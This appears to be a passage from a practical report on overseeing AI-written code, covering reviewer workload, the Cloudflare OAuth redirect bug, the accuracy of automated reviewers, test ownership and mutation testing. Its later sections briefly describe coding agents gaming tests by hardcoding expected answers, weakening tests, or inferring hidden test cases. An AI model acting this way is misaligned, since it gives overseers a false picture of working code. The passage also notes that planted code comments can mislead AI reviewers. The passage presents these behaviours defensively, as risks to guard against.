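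All three experiments used the kind of code people write. Fewer studies have looked at how people treat code from an AI, and most of them measure something other than detection. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of how reviewers judge AI-written pull requests, lists several. Perry and colleagues gave 47 people security-related programming tasks. Those with an AI assistant wrote less secure code and were more likely to believe it was secure. These participants were writing code rather than reviewing it, but the result is another reason not to count the developer who prompted the agent as an independent reader. Tang and colleagues had 28 students check and repair AI-written code, and told only some of them that an AI had written it. Those students did better and had a higher mental workload.

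*Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026) separates the effect of believing that an AI wrote the code from the effect of the code itself. Developers reviewed four Python files of about 77 lines each, for up to ten minutes a file, while an eye tracker recorded their gaze. The files came from well-known open-source projects as they stood before October 2021, so all the code was human-written. Some participants saw comments attributing certain passages to a fictional AI tool, and others saw the same passages without the comments. The labelled code got the same scrutiny but more time, so the label seems to slow reviewers down and may not change what they look at.

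AI assistance for the reviewer hasn't clearly solved the problem either. Kamalı and colleagues cite a study in which reviewers with AI help raised more minor issues but found no more of the serious defects. They suspect the tool draws reviewers' attention to easy problems.

None of these experiments measured how many vulnerabilities professional reviewers catch in code written by a current agent. Until one does, the older detection rates are the best guide, and a team would be optimistic to expect higher rates just because the code is neater. The most useful finding for practice is the eightfold effect of asking reviewers about security. A question such as "which line stops one customer from reading another's invoice?" gives the reviewer something more specific to look for than "please review".

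### The check that Cloudflare's specialists missed

A library that Cloudflare published in early 2025 is a good test of how much a reviewer's expertise helps, because its reviewers knew the subject well and said they had read everything.

The library implements OAuth, a standard that lets an application act for a user at another service without learning the user's password. Suppose a customer wants a bookkeeping app to collect invoices from the shop. The app sends the customer's browser to the shop, where the customer approves the access. The shop then sends the browser back to the app's address with a short-lived code, which the app exchanges for an access token. Each app registers its return addresses beforehand, because if the shop sent the code to whatever address the request contained, an attacker could put in their own.

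An OAuth server should therefore check the return address against the registered list twice, once when the request arrives and again when the app exchanges the code. Cloudflare's library did only the second check. The first is much more important, according to NVD's *CVE-2025-4143 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database. By the time of the second check, the server has already sent the code to the wrong address.

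An attack worked only if the victim had authorised an app before, the service approved returning apps automatically, and the attacker lured the victim to a malicious website. The attacker could then potentially steal the victim's credentials for that service and impersonate them. Cloudflare rated the severity at 6.0 out of 10. The US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no exploitation in its assessment of 1 May 2025, which is included in MITRE's *Missing validation of redirect_uri on authorize endpoint* (2025), the entry in the public register of vulnerabilities. Version 0.0.5 of the library fixed the vulnerability, according to OSV's *GHSA-4pc9-x2fx-p7vj* (2025), a listing in an open vulnerability database.

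Cloudflare states on the project's page that its engineers wrote the library largely with Claude's help and prompted Claude again for most of the corrections. It also claims that security experts "thoroughly reviewed and cross-referenced" every line with the RFCs, the documents that define internet standards. The main developer was Kenton Varda, the lead engineer of Cloudflare Workers, the platform the library runs on. He was sceptical at first and expected to laugh at the result. He later wrote, under the name kentonv, that most of the work took about five days spread over a month and would have taken weeks or perhaps months by hand. He called a well-known standard on a well-known platform a "pretty ideal use case" for AI.

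In a note in the advisory, the library's author writes that he "knew what he was doing but flubbed it". He had known the requirement and thought about it a lot during the design, but then forgot to make sure that the check was in the code.

If the reviewers worked as the project's page describes, they compared each line of code with the requirement behind it in the standard. That procedure would miss a requirement that no line implements. The existing check may have made the gap harder to notice, because anyone who searched the file for a comparison of return addresses would have found one. These are guesses about how the gap survived, since the public records don't describe the review.

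Working from the standard to the code would have had a better chance of finding the problem. The reviewer writes down the line that fulfils each mandatory requirement, and would have needed two line numbers for the return address. The 2022 checklist result is a reason for caution, since even a tailored list did not help. Having to give a line number makes a list harder to tick from memory, but none of the experiments above tested whether this helps.

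A test is the stronger candidate for catching the missing check. It would send a request with an unregistered return address and expect a refusal. *CVE-2025-4143*, an analysis by the security vendor Miggo, shows that the fix added such a test along with the missing check. If someone had written the test from the standard at the start, it would have failed on its first run, even if people were tired or had forgotten something. How to write tests for checks that nobody has written yet is part of the question of who owns the tests.

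The library also had a flaw in its implementation of PKCE, a protection that makes an app prove it requested the authorization code. According to GCVE's *CVE-2025-4144* (2025), the library included this check, but an attacker could make the library skip it. A test that left out the proof would probably have exposed this flaw too.

The case shows that experts who know a requirement and read every line can still miss that no code implements it. It doesn't show that Claude is worse than people at avoiding such omissions. The advisory describes this one as a basic and well-known mistake, and there is no human-written version of the library to compare.

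### How often anybody reads at all

People read Cloudflare's library, but most pull requests by agents on GitHub show no written sign of a human reader. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 of them in public repositories that at least 100 users had starred (bookmarked). About 61% had no recorded review. Of the 12,975 that did, 59% had comments only from AI systems, 10% only from people and 31% from both, so people had commented on 16% of all the pull requests.

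Those numbers suggest that people approve AI code with little scrutiny, but they have no baseline. The study provides one by comparing pull requests from agents and people in the same repositories. Each share in the table is out of all pull requests in its column, and some shares, such as those in the last row, are calculated from the study's counts.

| | By agents, all repositories | By agents, same repositories | By people, same repositories |
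|---|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 33,596 | 9,616 | 5,574 |
| No written review | 61% | 29% | 35% |
| Comments from AI only | 23% | 41% | 35% |
| At least one human comment | 16% | 30% | 31% |
| Human comments classed as review, per 100 pull requests | 21 | 43 | 74 |

In the same repositories, people commented on 30% of the agents' pull requests (2,896 of 9,616) and 31% of those by people (1,718 of 5,574). The agents' pull requests were slightly more likely to get a review of some kind. So the 61% comes largely from the other repositories, which account for 23,980 of the agents' pull requests. Of these, 74% had no written review and 10% had a human comment. Many of these repositories may belong to people who work alone and have nobody to ask for a review, but the study doesn't test this.

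Human comments were equally frequent on agents' and people's pull requests, but their content differed. On agents' pull requests, 26% of the human comments were instructions to an AI system, such as telling it to fix a formatting error, compared with under 2% on people's. Excluding those instructions and messages to other automated tools, agents' pull requests drew 43 human review comments per hundred, and people's drew 74. The study did not control for the size or difficulty of the changes, which could explain part of the gap.

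Even the 43 is an overestimate, because the category includes every human comment not addressed to a machine, such as "thanks", "done" and "lgtm" ("looks good to me"). Duma and colleagues tried to separate such remarks from real criticism but gave up because their annotators disagreed too often. The sorting was otherwise reliable and matched a manual check on 96.5% of 800 comments.

The 61% figure also errs in the opposite direction, because the study counts a pull request without comments as unreviewed even if somebody read it for an hour before approving it. A "lgtm" from somebody who never opened a file counts as a review. The data don't record how much code people read, and they come from open-source projects, so they don't measure how well review holds up inside a company whose agents produce more code each month.

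A company can make its own record more informative with little effort. It can log instructions to agents separately from comments on the code, as Duma and colleagues recommend for anyone who uses these counts to measure oversight. It can also ask each approver to write one sentence on what they checked. A sentence such as "Line 14 rejects invoices that belong to another customer" takes ten seconds to write, and it is hard to write without looking for that check in the code.

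## When there is more code than people can read

A team can work out in advance whether it has enough time to review its code carefully. Suppose the online shop has ten reviewers who each spend five hours a week on review and read 300 lines an hour, for a total of 15,000 lines a week. If 400 pull requests of 61 lines each arrive in that week, they bring 24,400 lines, so even conscientious reviewers would leave 9,400 lines (39%) unread.

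The 300 lines an hour is an assumption, and a fast pace for code that handles refunds. The 61 lines are the median length of a pull request in April 2026 at a company studied in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026). Using the median understates the gap, because long pull requests contain far more than their share of the lines. The average at that company works out at about 288 lines. At that length, 400 pull requests contain 115,200 lines, and ten reviewers can read 13% of them. Some of those lines come from other programs and nobody needs to read them, so the true gap is probably between the two figures.

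### The choices and their costs

| Choice | What it means for the shop | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Merge fewer changes | At most 245 pull requests a week | The other 155 wait or never happen, and the shop loses much of the speed it wanted from the agents |
| Add reviewers | 17 reviewers instead of ten, or ten who each review for just over eight hours a week | Less time for other work, and new reviewers don't know the code yet |
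| Read more lightly | 488 lines an hour, or about seven seconds a line | Reviewers miss more faults, and the record of approvals looks the same as before |
| Automate review | An AI system reads all 24,400 lines | The shop depends on what the system can find, and nobody learns the code by reading it |
| Review selectively | People read the 15,000 lines where a fault would do the most harm | Nobody reads the rest, including any change that somebody put in the wrong risk tier |

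Adding reviewers works only until the volume of code grows again. If the agents double their output, the shop needs 33 reviewers. Developers can respond to a limit on the number of pull requests by making each one longer, so the limit should apply to lines of code. If nobody decides how to handle the volume, reviewers read less carefully, because a hurried reviewer can approve a change in a minute without anyone noticing.

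### A company whose output tripled

In June 2025 the technology chief of an unnamed mid-sized business software company set its engineers the goal of using AI to double, within a year, the number of pull requests merged per engineer per month. The company put no limit on spending for AI coding tools. It gave He and colleagues its records for 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests, from January 2024 to April 2026, and took no part in the analysis.

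The researchers compared each developer's monthly pull requests with the same person's earlier output, then removed the change over the same months among colleagues whose use of AI did not change. For example, if a developer goes from 20 pull requests a month to 30 after starting to use AI, while those colleagues go from 20 to 24, the estimated effect of AI is a 25% increase (30 divided by 24). The researchers used this difference-in-differences design because a simple before-and-after comparison would include the effects of everything else that changed in those months, and comparing users of AI with non-users would mislead because the early users already produced far more than their colleagues. The design assumes that, without AI, the developer's output would have changed at the same rate as the colleagues' output. Output was flat before people started using the tools, which supports the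 assumption but does not prove it.

The estimate covers 564 developers with at least three active months, of whom 113 never adopted the tools. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and kept rising with use, to about 46% above the earlier level by April 2026. Two stricter methods, which compare each adopter only with developers who had not yet adopted, gave average gains of 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. The researchers argue that these methods understate an effect that grows over time. AI probably raised output, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

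Whatever caused the increase, there were 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 and 1.5 times as many people reviewing them, so the load on each reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a person fell from about 39% to 21%. The share with an automated review rose from about 19% to about 84%.

Falling percentages of a growing total are hard to interpret, so the table converts them into counts. It starts from 100 pull requests in early 2025 and multiplies the study's rounded percentages by the growth in volume, so the counts are approximate. The row for automated reviews overlaps with the others.

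| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| A person wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved without a comment | 50 | 146 |
| No person reviewed it | 11 | 99 |
| An automated reviewer reviewed it | 19 | 260 |

People at the company commented on more pull requests than before, but the increase roughly matched the growth in the number of reviewers. The median reviewer wrote comments in about three reviews a month throughout. Human approvals without any written comment roughly doubled per reviewer, and the number of pull requests that no person reviewed increased ninefold.

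The study found no sign of a sudden increase in faults getting through. The share of pull requests that the company later reverted fell slightly. Developers opened more bug fixes in the same repository within a week of merging AI-written code, but they also opened more new features, by about the same margin. They were doing more work overall, without a disproportionate rise in repairs.

He and colleagues call these measures coarse. A revert happens only when somebody notices the fault, and the percentage can fall because the total grew. The company decided which pull requests to label as AI-written, and it may have used AI for safer changes. The researchers also couldn't see which files each fix touched, so they couldn't link a fix to the change that made it necessary. Bug fixes per developer grew 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. Without the company's list of known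 faults, nobody can tell whether the extra fixes repaired old code or new AI-written code. The study makes a sudden collapse in quality unlikely, but it could have missed a slow decline.

After the researchers accounted for the author, the month and the size of the change, AI-written pull requests also took about 20% longer from the first human review to the merge, and 22% longer in total. They received about 9% more human comments but went through no more rounds of revision. The company's overall delays grew in 2025. They shrank again in 2026, mostly because more changes received no human comment. Among changes that did get a written comment, the slowest tenth took at least 63 hours before the surge, 114 at its peak and still about 73 in 2026.

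This is one company, with generous budgets and a public target. Open-source projects on GitHub seem to have gone the other way. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, found that the share of merged agent-written pull requests with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% in early 2026, the usual rate for code by people. But the developer who had started the agent was the only person to examine 40.1% of the agents' pull requests, while 21.5% of people's pull requests had no independent reviewer. Independent review therefore looks less common for agents' code than for people's if that developer counts as the author, and more common if the developer counts as a reviewer.

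### How an automated reviewer works

An automated reviewer receives a copy of the repository, the changed lines and the pull request description. Like a coding agent, it can open other files, search them and run programs. It returns a list of findings, usually in order of severity, and sometimes a verdict. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, logged the steps that ten AI models took during reviews. About 75% of the steps were reading or searching, and only 8% ran code.

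Many companies, including Anthropic, divide the work among several reviewers, each with a narrow task and its own context. On the shop's invoice page, one might look only for missing permission checks, another for input that reaches the PDF package unchanged, and a third for errors in the tax calculation. A last step combines the findings and discards those without proof. It would discard "The ownership check may be missing" but keep "I signed in as customer A, requested invoice 1042 and received customer B's file", which a developer can repeat in a minute.

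The reviewers in a November 2026 experiment mostly met that standard. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026), by Shen, Zhang and Wang, 216 of the 232 reviews that rejected a change included either an input and the wrong result it produced, or a command and its output.

Dividing the work has a weaker record. Yang and colleagues tried several arrangements of multiple agents with one OpenAI model. On average, these caught 2.8 percentage points more bugs for 3.7 times the cost. Asking a single reviewer for a more comprehensive list gained 5.3 points at about the same cost. Pooling the findings of three different models, from two companies, worked no better than pooling three runs of one model, which gives little reason to expect that mixing models will cancel out shared blind spots. Checking by a second agent may do more to remove false alarms, which the experiment didn't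 measure.

### How much automated reviewers catch

Yang and colleagues built a benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks, from 1,000 real bugs in 98 open-source repositories. Human reviewers had caught half of the bugs before the merge, and the other half were found only afterwards. The researchers gave each AI model the pull request that introduced the bug, without saying that there was one. Claude Opus 5 described the bug in its first five comments in 71.9% of the tasks, taking about ten minutes and costing $2.97 on average. At that price, reviewing the shop's 400 weekly pull requests would cost nearly $1,200. Claude Opus 4.6, from five months earlier, described the bug in 47.7% of the tasks. Most of the researchers work at Microsoft, which sells the review software they used for the tests.

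The study also reports that people alone catch 50% of the bugs, and 82.1% together with the best agent. The 50% follows from how the researchers chose the bugs, so it doesn't measure human skill. The set also leaves out bugs that nobody ever found. The more useful result is that the agent caught 64.2% of the bugs that human reviewers had let through.

Results were up to 25.5% worse on 800 further tasks from two very large private repositories at one company. Only 23% of the bugs in those tasks were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46% in the open-source set. Finding the rest required knowledge of other files or of the product, as with the shop's missing ownership check. Across the models, the reviewers opened the file with the bug 95.6% of the time but described the bug correctly only 56.2% of the time. Like people, they also did worse on large changes and on changes that mixed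 several kinds of file.

Some reviewing models relied on the author's account of the code. In one task, every model accepted a faulty condition because a code comment and the pull request description both stated what the code was supposed to do. An attacker could write such a comment to hide a planted fault.

Shen and colleagues tested whether AI reviewers stop bugs, which is different from finding them. They took 90 changes that AI agents had written for Django, a widely used framework for building websites. All 90 passed the ordinary tests, but according to a stricter set of tests and a later check of the labels, 55 were wrong and 35 were correct. Three Claude 5.5 models reviewed each change at low, medium and high effort, a setting that controls how much work the model does before it answers.

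| Model | Wrong changes accepted, low effort | Wrong changes accepted, high effort | Correct changes rejected, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 67% | 45% | 2 of 35 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 65% | 49% | 3 of 35 |
| Haiku 5.5 | 78% | 51% | 4 of 35 |

Even the best setting accepted 45% of the wrong changes. Suppose 17 of every 100 changes are wrong, about the rate for Django in the underlying data. Opus 5.5 at high effort would accept about 8 of the 17 and reject about 5 of the 83 correct ones. The share of accepted changes that are correct would rise from 83% to 91%. Medium effort gave Opus almost the same result for 20% less money, while the two smaller models needed high effort.

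Two of the three authors work for Trust My Bot, whose product uses AI review to decide whether code may go forward. Their conclusion that no setting is a strong gate goes against their commercial interest. But the study may underrate the AI reviewers, because for 32 of the 55 wrong changes, the original request may not call for the behaviour that the stricter test checks. Only six changes clearly broke a stated requirement, and Opus at medium or high effort accepted one of those. A Claude model classified the changes after the results were in, and six cases are too few for a firm estimate.

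Of the 290 reviews that accepted a wrong change, 111 described the defect in their comments. A team that merges code based on AI verdicts should therefore hold a change for human review if the comments describe a functional defect, whatever the verdict.

*From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues, 2026) looks less favorable to automation, but it studied older review tools and used different measures. It examined agent-written pull requests on GitHub. Where only automated tools had commented, 45.2% of the pull requests were merged, compared with 68.4% where only people had. In 59 of the 98 abandoned pull requests with only automated comments, fewer than a third of the comments contained words that suggest a serious problem, such as a crash or security fault.

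The researchers concluded that noisy comments contribute to abandonment, but they didn't measure the comments on merged pull requests, which may have been just as noisy. Pull requests without human comments may also come from projects where nobody was paying attention, and those projects would merge fewer pull requests anyway. Many of the tools in the sample were security scanners rather than general reviewers. The study is better evidence of how annoying these tools were than of how many bugs they missed.

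Anthropic, which sells an automated reviewer, reports that the share of its own pull requests with substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54% after it introduced automated review. These figures don't measure how many of the comments were right or how many faults the reviewer missed. Anthropic also estimates that its reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents. This estimate is more informative because it concerns faults that did real damage, but a test on past incidents can't measure how often the reviewer raises false alarms.

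### Letting a new reviewer comment before it can block or approve

All these results come from other people's code, so a company can't know how well an AI reviewer will do on its own code until it tries one. The usual method is a trial period like Anthropic's shadow mode, in which the AI reviewer only comments and people keep reviewing as before.

A team can start by testing the reviewer on bugs it has already fixed, as Yang and colleagues recommend. It takes recent bug fixes, traces the repaired lines back to the pull requests that introduced them, and gives the reviewer those pull requests as they stood at the time. The reviewer must not see the later history, because it contains the fix. This takes little effort and produces a first detection rate within days, though only for the kinds of fault that the team eventually found.

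During the live trial, the shop should record the verdict the AI reviewer would have given as well as its comments, since the two can disagree. For some pull requests, the human reviewers should write down their findings before they see the AI's. Otherwise the AI's comments may influence what they look for, and agreement with the AI will mean little. Silent approvals are no use for comparison either. If a person approves a change in 40 seconds and the AI approves it too, the team learns nothing about how well either one reviews code.

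Suppose that over four weeks people find 80 faults, and the reviewer independently finds 50 of them. It also reports 130 other problems, of which 20 are real faults that people missed. The reviewer is useful as a second reader, because those 20 faults would otherwise have reached customers. It isn't ready to approve changes alone, because it missed 30 of the 80 faults that people found. It isn't ready to block changes either, because 110 of its 180 comments were wrong or trivial, and developers would soon stop reading them. The trial should also include deliberately malicious changes, as Anthropic's does.

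The team can then let the AI reviewer approve changes one risk tier at a time, beginning with harmless internal tools. It should repeat at least the test on past bugs whenever the underlying model changes, because some newer models in the benchmark caught more bugs overall but missed some that their predecessors had found. A model change can also raise costs sharply. With one combination of model and software, the reviewer started nine helper agents per review, while an older model had hardly used any.

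### Should people stop reading every line?

Some practitioners conclude from this that line-by-line human review is now done only for show, and that teams should admit it. Others insist that someone must read the code in order to answer for it. Agarwal and colleagues collected arguments on both sides from 3,100 blog articles and Reddit threads. They used an AI model to label the passages, then built by hand a theory of how coding agents affect review, which they present as a set of claims to test. The sources over-represent early adopters and companies with something to sell, so they are better evidence of which arguments exist than of how common each one is.

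Those who would give up line-by-line reading argue that reviewers cannot keep up with the volume of code. "Reviewer throughput grows linearly with headcount", one of them writes, while AI multiplies the output of every developer. Another predicts that teams without an automated first pass will have to accept that "human review becomes performative". They think people should decide what to build and which rules must hold, and then audit the results. The best evidence for their position is that silent approvals doubled in the study by He and colleagues, although some of those approvals may have followed careful reading.

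The case for human review depends less on finding faults than on having people who understand the code. "When no human has deeply reviewed the logic, nobody owns it", one practitioner writes. Reviewers learn the code by reading it, and they need that knowledge when something breaks at night or an agent proposes a harmful change that sounds sensible. Agarwal and colleagues also describe a loop in which overloaded reviewers read less closely, learn less and become worse at reviewing. If they are right, a company could lose the ability to check its agents when it depends on them most. The loop is plausible, but the evidence for it is practitioners' accounts, and no experiment in the study tests it.

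The evidence on finding faults supports neither making people read everything nor leaving everything to AI. An automated reviewer catches many bugs that people miss, and people who are short of time stop commenting. In the benchmark, though, the agents were better at finding severe bugs, and people were better at finding problems that make code hard to maintain. Both findings concern bugs in open-source code, and the agents did worse in the large private repositories that most resemble a company's own. Yang and colleagues conclude that skipping human review is acceptable only for narrow changes where a fault would do little harm.

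Answering for code doesn't strictly require reading every line. The owner of the shop's refund code can answer for a change to it if she knows what the code must never do, which checks would reveal a breach, and how to undo the change. She can't do that if she has only clicked "approve". But she probably had to read a good deal of the code to learn this, so the shop should set aside some reading time for understanding. If each of the ten reviewers spends one of their five hours reading ordinary changes from start to finish, together they can still read 12,000 lines of risky changes a week.

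Teams should record when nobody has read a change. Suppose a customer receives somebody else's invoice on a Saturday. If the log shows an approval without comments, the engineer on duty may lose an hour looking for the approver, expecting them to understand the code, and then find that they never opened the file. If the change had been labeled "automated review only", the engineer would have gone straight to the code.

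## Who writes the tests, who owns them and where they are kept

Tests run on every change, including changes that no person has read, so they become more valuable as agents write more of the code. But the shop can have thousands of passing tests and still show one customer another customer's invoice.

### What a test gains from being in the main repository

Suppose the test for the shop's invoice page sits in the main repository, next to the page's code. An agent moves the page to a new address and updates the test in the same pull request, so a reviewer sees both edits together. CI runs the test on that pull request and on every later one, and a failure blocks the merge. The developer who started the change hears about a failure within minutes, while it is still easy to fix. The code owners list also names a team for the test file, so a developer who can't tell whether the test or the page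 is wrong knows whom to ask.

Now suppose a separate quality team keeps the test in its own repository and runs it on Sunday nights. By then the shop has merged 400 pull requests, any of which could have caused a failure. Finding the right one by repeatedly halving the list takes about nine test runs. Customers may have had the fault since Monday, and the alert goes to people who didn't make the change and may not be able to edit the code.

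A test kept outside the main repository can also stop working without failing. Say it signs in as Ben, asks for Anna's invoice at the old address and expects the answer "not found". Once the page has moved, the old address answers "not found" to everybody, so the test still passes every Sunday but no longer checks whether Ben can see Anna's invoice. An agent that searches the main repository for the old address before moving the page would find the test only if it were stored there.

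The best-known account of how useful such tests are comes from *Testing Overview*, Bender's chapter in Google's book on software engineering. In 2005, releases of the program that answers Google's search queries had become slow and faulty, and at one point Google had to undo more than 80% of them because of bugs that affected users. The team's technical lead then required tests with all new code and ran them continuously. Within a year the number of emergency releases halved, although the team was making more changes than ever. This is Google's own history of one team, with no comparison group, so other improvements may have helped.

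When every test is kept in the main repository, slow tests delay every change. Google sorts its tests by the resources they use. Small tests run in a single process, medium ones on a single machine, and large ones across several machines. Google aims for roughly 80% of tests to check a small piece of code, 15% to check how a few parts work together and 5% to check the whole system. Teams often run the large tests only when they build a release, so even a test in the right repository may run late. The shop should make sure its test of who can read an invoice is a fast one.

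Unreliable tests are the other drawback. If the shop has 500 tests and each one fails at random once in 1,000 runs, about 39% of pull requests will hit a false alarm. Bender reports that some Google engineers skipped slow or erratic tests when submitting changes. An agent may instead try to fix code that was never broken. One of a test owner's duties is to fix or remove such tests quickly.

### Google's rule about who must write the test

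When new employees ask what they should test, Google tells them to test everything they don't want to break. Its engineers call this the Beyoncé Rule, after one of the singer's lyrics: "If you liked it, then you shoulda put a test on it." If another team's change to shared code passes all of your tests but still breaks your product, the rule makes you responsible for fixing the product and adding the missing test.

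For example, the shop's accounts team has a monthly report that reads invoice totals as whole cents. The infrastructure team changes the shared money code to return euros, and every test passes. The next report shows a €110 invoice as €1.10. Under Google's rule, the accounts team repairs the report and writes a test that fails if the unit changes again.

The accounts team knows what its report needs, while the infrastructure team can't know every use of its code, so the rule makes sense even though it can seem unfair to the accounts team, which did nothing. The rule suits coding agents for the same reason. When Bender described Google's repository, roughly half of the 25 million lines that changed each week came from automated systems. Such systems can't ask colleagues who relies on a function, but CI will stop an agent that breaks a dependency someone has written a test for.

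The rule determines who repairs the damage only after it has happened. That is acceptable for a monthly report but not for a leaked invoice, so code owners should ask for the test before the first merge of code in the login and payments tier.

Under the rule, a test and the code it runs can have different owners. The infrastructure team owns the money code, and the accounts team owns the test that checks its report. The infrastructure team needs the accounts team's approval to delete that test.

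### Two passing tests and a missing one

An AI has written the function that fetches an invoice, together with two tests. Invoice 1041 belongs to Anna, and invoice 9999 doesn't exist.

```
function get_invoice(user, number):
    invoice = find_invoice(number)
    if invoice is missing or invoice.owner != user:
        return "not found"
    return invoice

test "owner gets the invoice":
    expect get_invoice(anna, 1041) to be invoice 1041

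test "missing invoice gives an error":
    expect get_invoice(anna, 9999) to be "not found"
```

The function is correct and both tests pass. Together they run all four lines inside the function, so its line coverage, the share of lines the tests run, is 100%. But neither test checks a request from the wrong customer, so if a later agent simplifies the third line to `if invoice is missing:`, both tests still pass, coverage is still 100%, and Ben can read Anna's invoice.

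Coverage can identify code that no test runs, but not whether the tests would catch a fault in the code they run. Bender adds that when teams set a minimum of, say, 80%, changes soon arrive with 80% coverage and no more. Coverage is even less informative when an AI writes the tests, because it can produce tests that run every line with almost no effort.

Mutation testing asks the more useful question directly. A tool breaks the code on purpose in one small way, runs the tests and records whether any of them failed. Then it restores the code and tries another break. On the invoice function it might try these four:

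| Deliberate break | Result with the two tests |
|---|---|
| Remove the check for a missing invoice | Caught. The second test gets a crash instead of "not found" |
| Remove the ownership check | Not caught. Both tests pass |
| Reverse the ownership check, so that it refuses the owner | Caught. Anna no longer gets her invoice |
| Return nothing instead of the invoice | Caught by the same test |

The tests catch three of the four breaks, and the one that survives points to the missing test:

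```
test "other customers are refused":
    expect get_invoice(ben, 1041) to be "not found"
```

With the third test in place, the tests catch all four.

The new test covers one customer, one invoice and one function, but the invariant is that no customer can ever read another's invoice. Other code could break it without using this function, such as a search box that lists invoices by address. A test that covers more of the invariant would create 20 customers with one invoice each and try every combination of customer and invoice on every page that returns invoices. On each page, 20 requests should succeed and 380 should fail. The test should get its list of pages from the program itself, so that it includes any page an agent has just added. Passing it still wouldn't prove that the invariant holds in cases the test didn't try.

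The shop should give these two tests different owners. The team that owns the invoice code should own the short test, because it will know whether "not found" is still the right answer after a redesign. The security engineer for customer accounts should own the test of the invariant, because any team can break the invariant and no product team has a reason to look after all of it. If the search team's change makes that test fail, the search team must change its code, and it can't edit the test without the security engineer's approval. It doesn't matter much whether a person or an AI wrote either test.

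### What mutation testing costs and what it can't find

If the shop merges 24,400 lines a week and the tool tries one break per line at 30 seconds each, it uses about 203 hours of computing, which is manageable because the runs can go in parallel. People's time is scarcer. If the tests miss one break in ten and each missed break takes two minutes to consider, that takes 81 hours a week, more than the 50 hours that the shop's ten reviewers have for all reviewing. Some missed breaks are also harmless. Changing "more than 0 items" to "at least 1 item" makes no difference when items are whole, so no test could catch it.

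Google deals with this by trying breaks only in the lines that a change touches and showing the developer a few of the breaks that survive the tests during code review. In *Does Mutation Testing Improve Testing Practices?*, Petrović and colleagues (2021) analysed almost 15 million breaks made at Google. Developers who saw them wrote more tests, and over time fewer breaks survived. The researchers also looked back at serious bugs that Google had already fixed. For about 70% of them, the tool would have shown a related surviving break during review of the faulty change, though a developer would still have had to act on it. Some of the researchers were Google employees.

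Meta has used the same idea to get better tests from AI. Its system plants a fault related to a stated concern, such as privacy, confirms that the existing tests miss it, and then writes a test that catches it. *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (Foster, Gulati, Harman and colleagues, 2025) reports that the system processed 10,795 classes (units of code) in Meta's Android apps and produced 9,095 faults and 571 tests. In trials on Messenger and WhatsApp, engineers accepted 73% of the proposed tests but judged only 36% relevant to privacy. The figures are Meta's own and come from models that are now old, and an engineer's acceptance doesn't show that a test will catch a real fault.

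A perfect mutation testing score doesn't mean the code is right. The agent that subtracted the €10 voucher before tax also wrote a test that expects €108. Any break in the calculation changes the €108, so the test fails and the tool counts the break as caught. Mutation testing measures how well the tests detect changes in the code's current behaviour. A person has to judge whether that behaviour is what the accountants wanted.

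### When the AI writes both the code and the tests

Coding agents sometimes satisfy a test without doing the task, for example by returning the expected answer as a fixed value. Misunderstanding the task, as with the €108 order, is just as serious. A team can take four precautions, separately or together.

The option that takes the least work is for a person to state the requirement, with a worked example, before the agent starts. The accountants can write "A €100 order with 20% tax and a €10 voucher comes to €110" into the issue in a minute. The example shows the agent that the voucher comes off after tax, and anyone can compare the number with the one in the test. The rule about who may download an invoice belongs in the issue too.

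The shop can also have a different author write the tests, either a person or a second agent that sees the issue and the function's name but not the code. The second agent can't copy a mistake from code it hasn't seen, but it can misread an ambiguous issue in the same way as the first agent, so the accountants' example is still necessary.

If every new test needed its owner's approval, the owners would soon be approving tests without reading them. The shop could require approval only for changing or removing existing tests. Suppose 300 of its 400 weekly pull requests add tests and 40 alter or remove old ones. At five minutes each, reviewing the 40 would take a little over three hours in total, and they include the changes most likely to hide a broken feature.

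The fourth precaution is that no pull request may weaken existing tests while it changes the code they check. CI can enforce this by running the old versions of the tests against the new code and listing the ones that fail. It should also list any test that the pull request deletes or switches off, because the harm may not appear until a later change breaks what that test used to check. Sometimes a test's expected result does have to change. If the tax rises from 20% to 21%, the right answer for the voucher order goes from €110 to €111, so the old test has to fail, and the accounts team can confirm the new figure in seconds. For refunds and logins, the shop might require a separate pull request that changes the test before the one that changes the code. The changed test would be marked as pending so that it doesn't block other work.

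People should read the tests for risky code even when they can't read all the code. Bender notes that nobody writes tests for the tests, so manual review is the main check on them. Google therefore wants a test to be obvious at a glance and discourages loops and conditions inside it. The three invoice tests meet that standard. A reviewer can read them in half a minute and might notice that Ben does not appear in the first two.

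### Tests that the author cannot see

A held-out test is one that the code's author, human or AI, can't see while writing the code. An agent that can read a test may fit its code to that case. The visible test might use the €100 order, while the held-out one uses a €50 order with 10% tax and a €5 voucher, which should come to €50. Code that subtracts the voucher before tax gives €49.50 and fails, as does code that always returns €110.

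Visible tests can make an agent's work look better than it is. In the Django experiment by Shen and colleagues, every change passed the ordinary tests, but many failed stricter ones. Some of the stricter tests may have required more than the request included, and held-out tests have the same weakness. If the code's author can't see a test, only the test's owner can point out that it is unfair.

Held-out tests also lose most of the benefits of being in the main repository. An agent that moves the invoice page can't update a test it can't see, so the test breaks or, worse, passes without checking anything. The developer gets little help fixing a failure, because a detailed error message would reveal the test. An agent that can retry after every refusal can gradually work out the hidden cases from the results. A held-out test can only use the product from outside, because internal functions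 may be renamed.

The shop can avoid some of this by keeping the held-out tests where agents can't read them and running them on every pull request. The author of a failing change learns which requirement it broke but not the exact input. A named owner sees the details and checks each month that every test can still fail. When a held-out test catches a real fault, the owner moves it to the main repository to guard against the same mistake and writes a new hidden one. A few dozen such tests for refunds, logins and customer data are probably enough. For ordinary product code, the visible tests do more good per hour of work.

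### Bun: a million new lines and an old test suite

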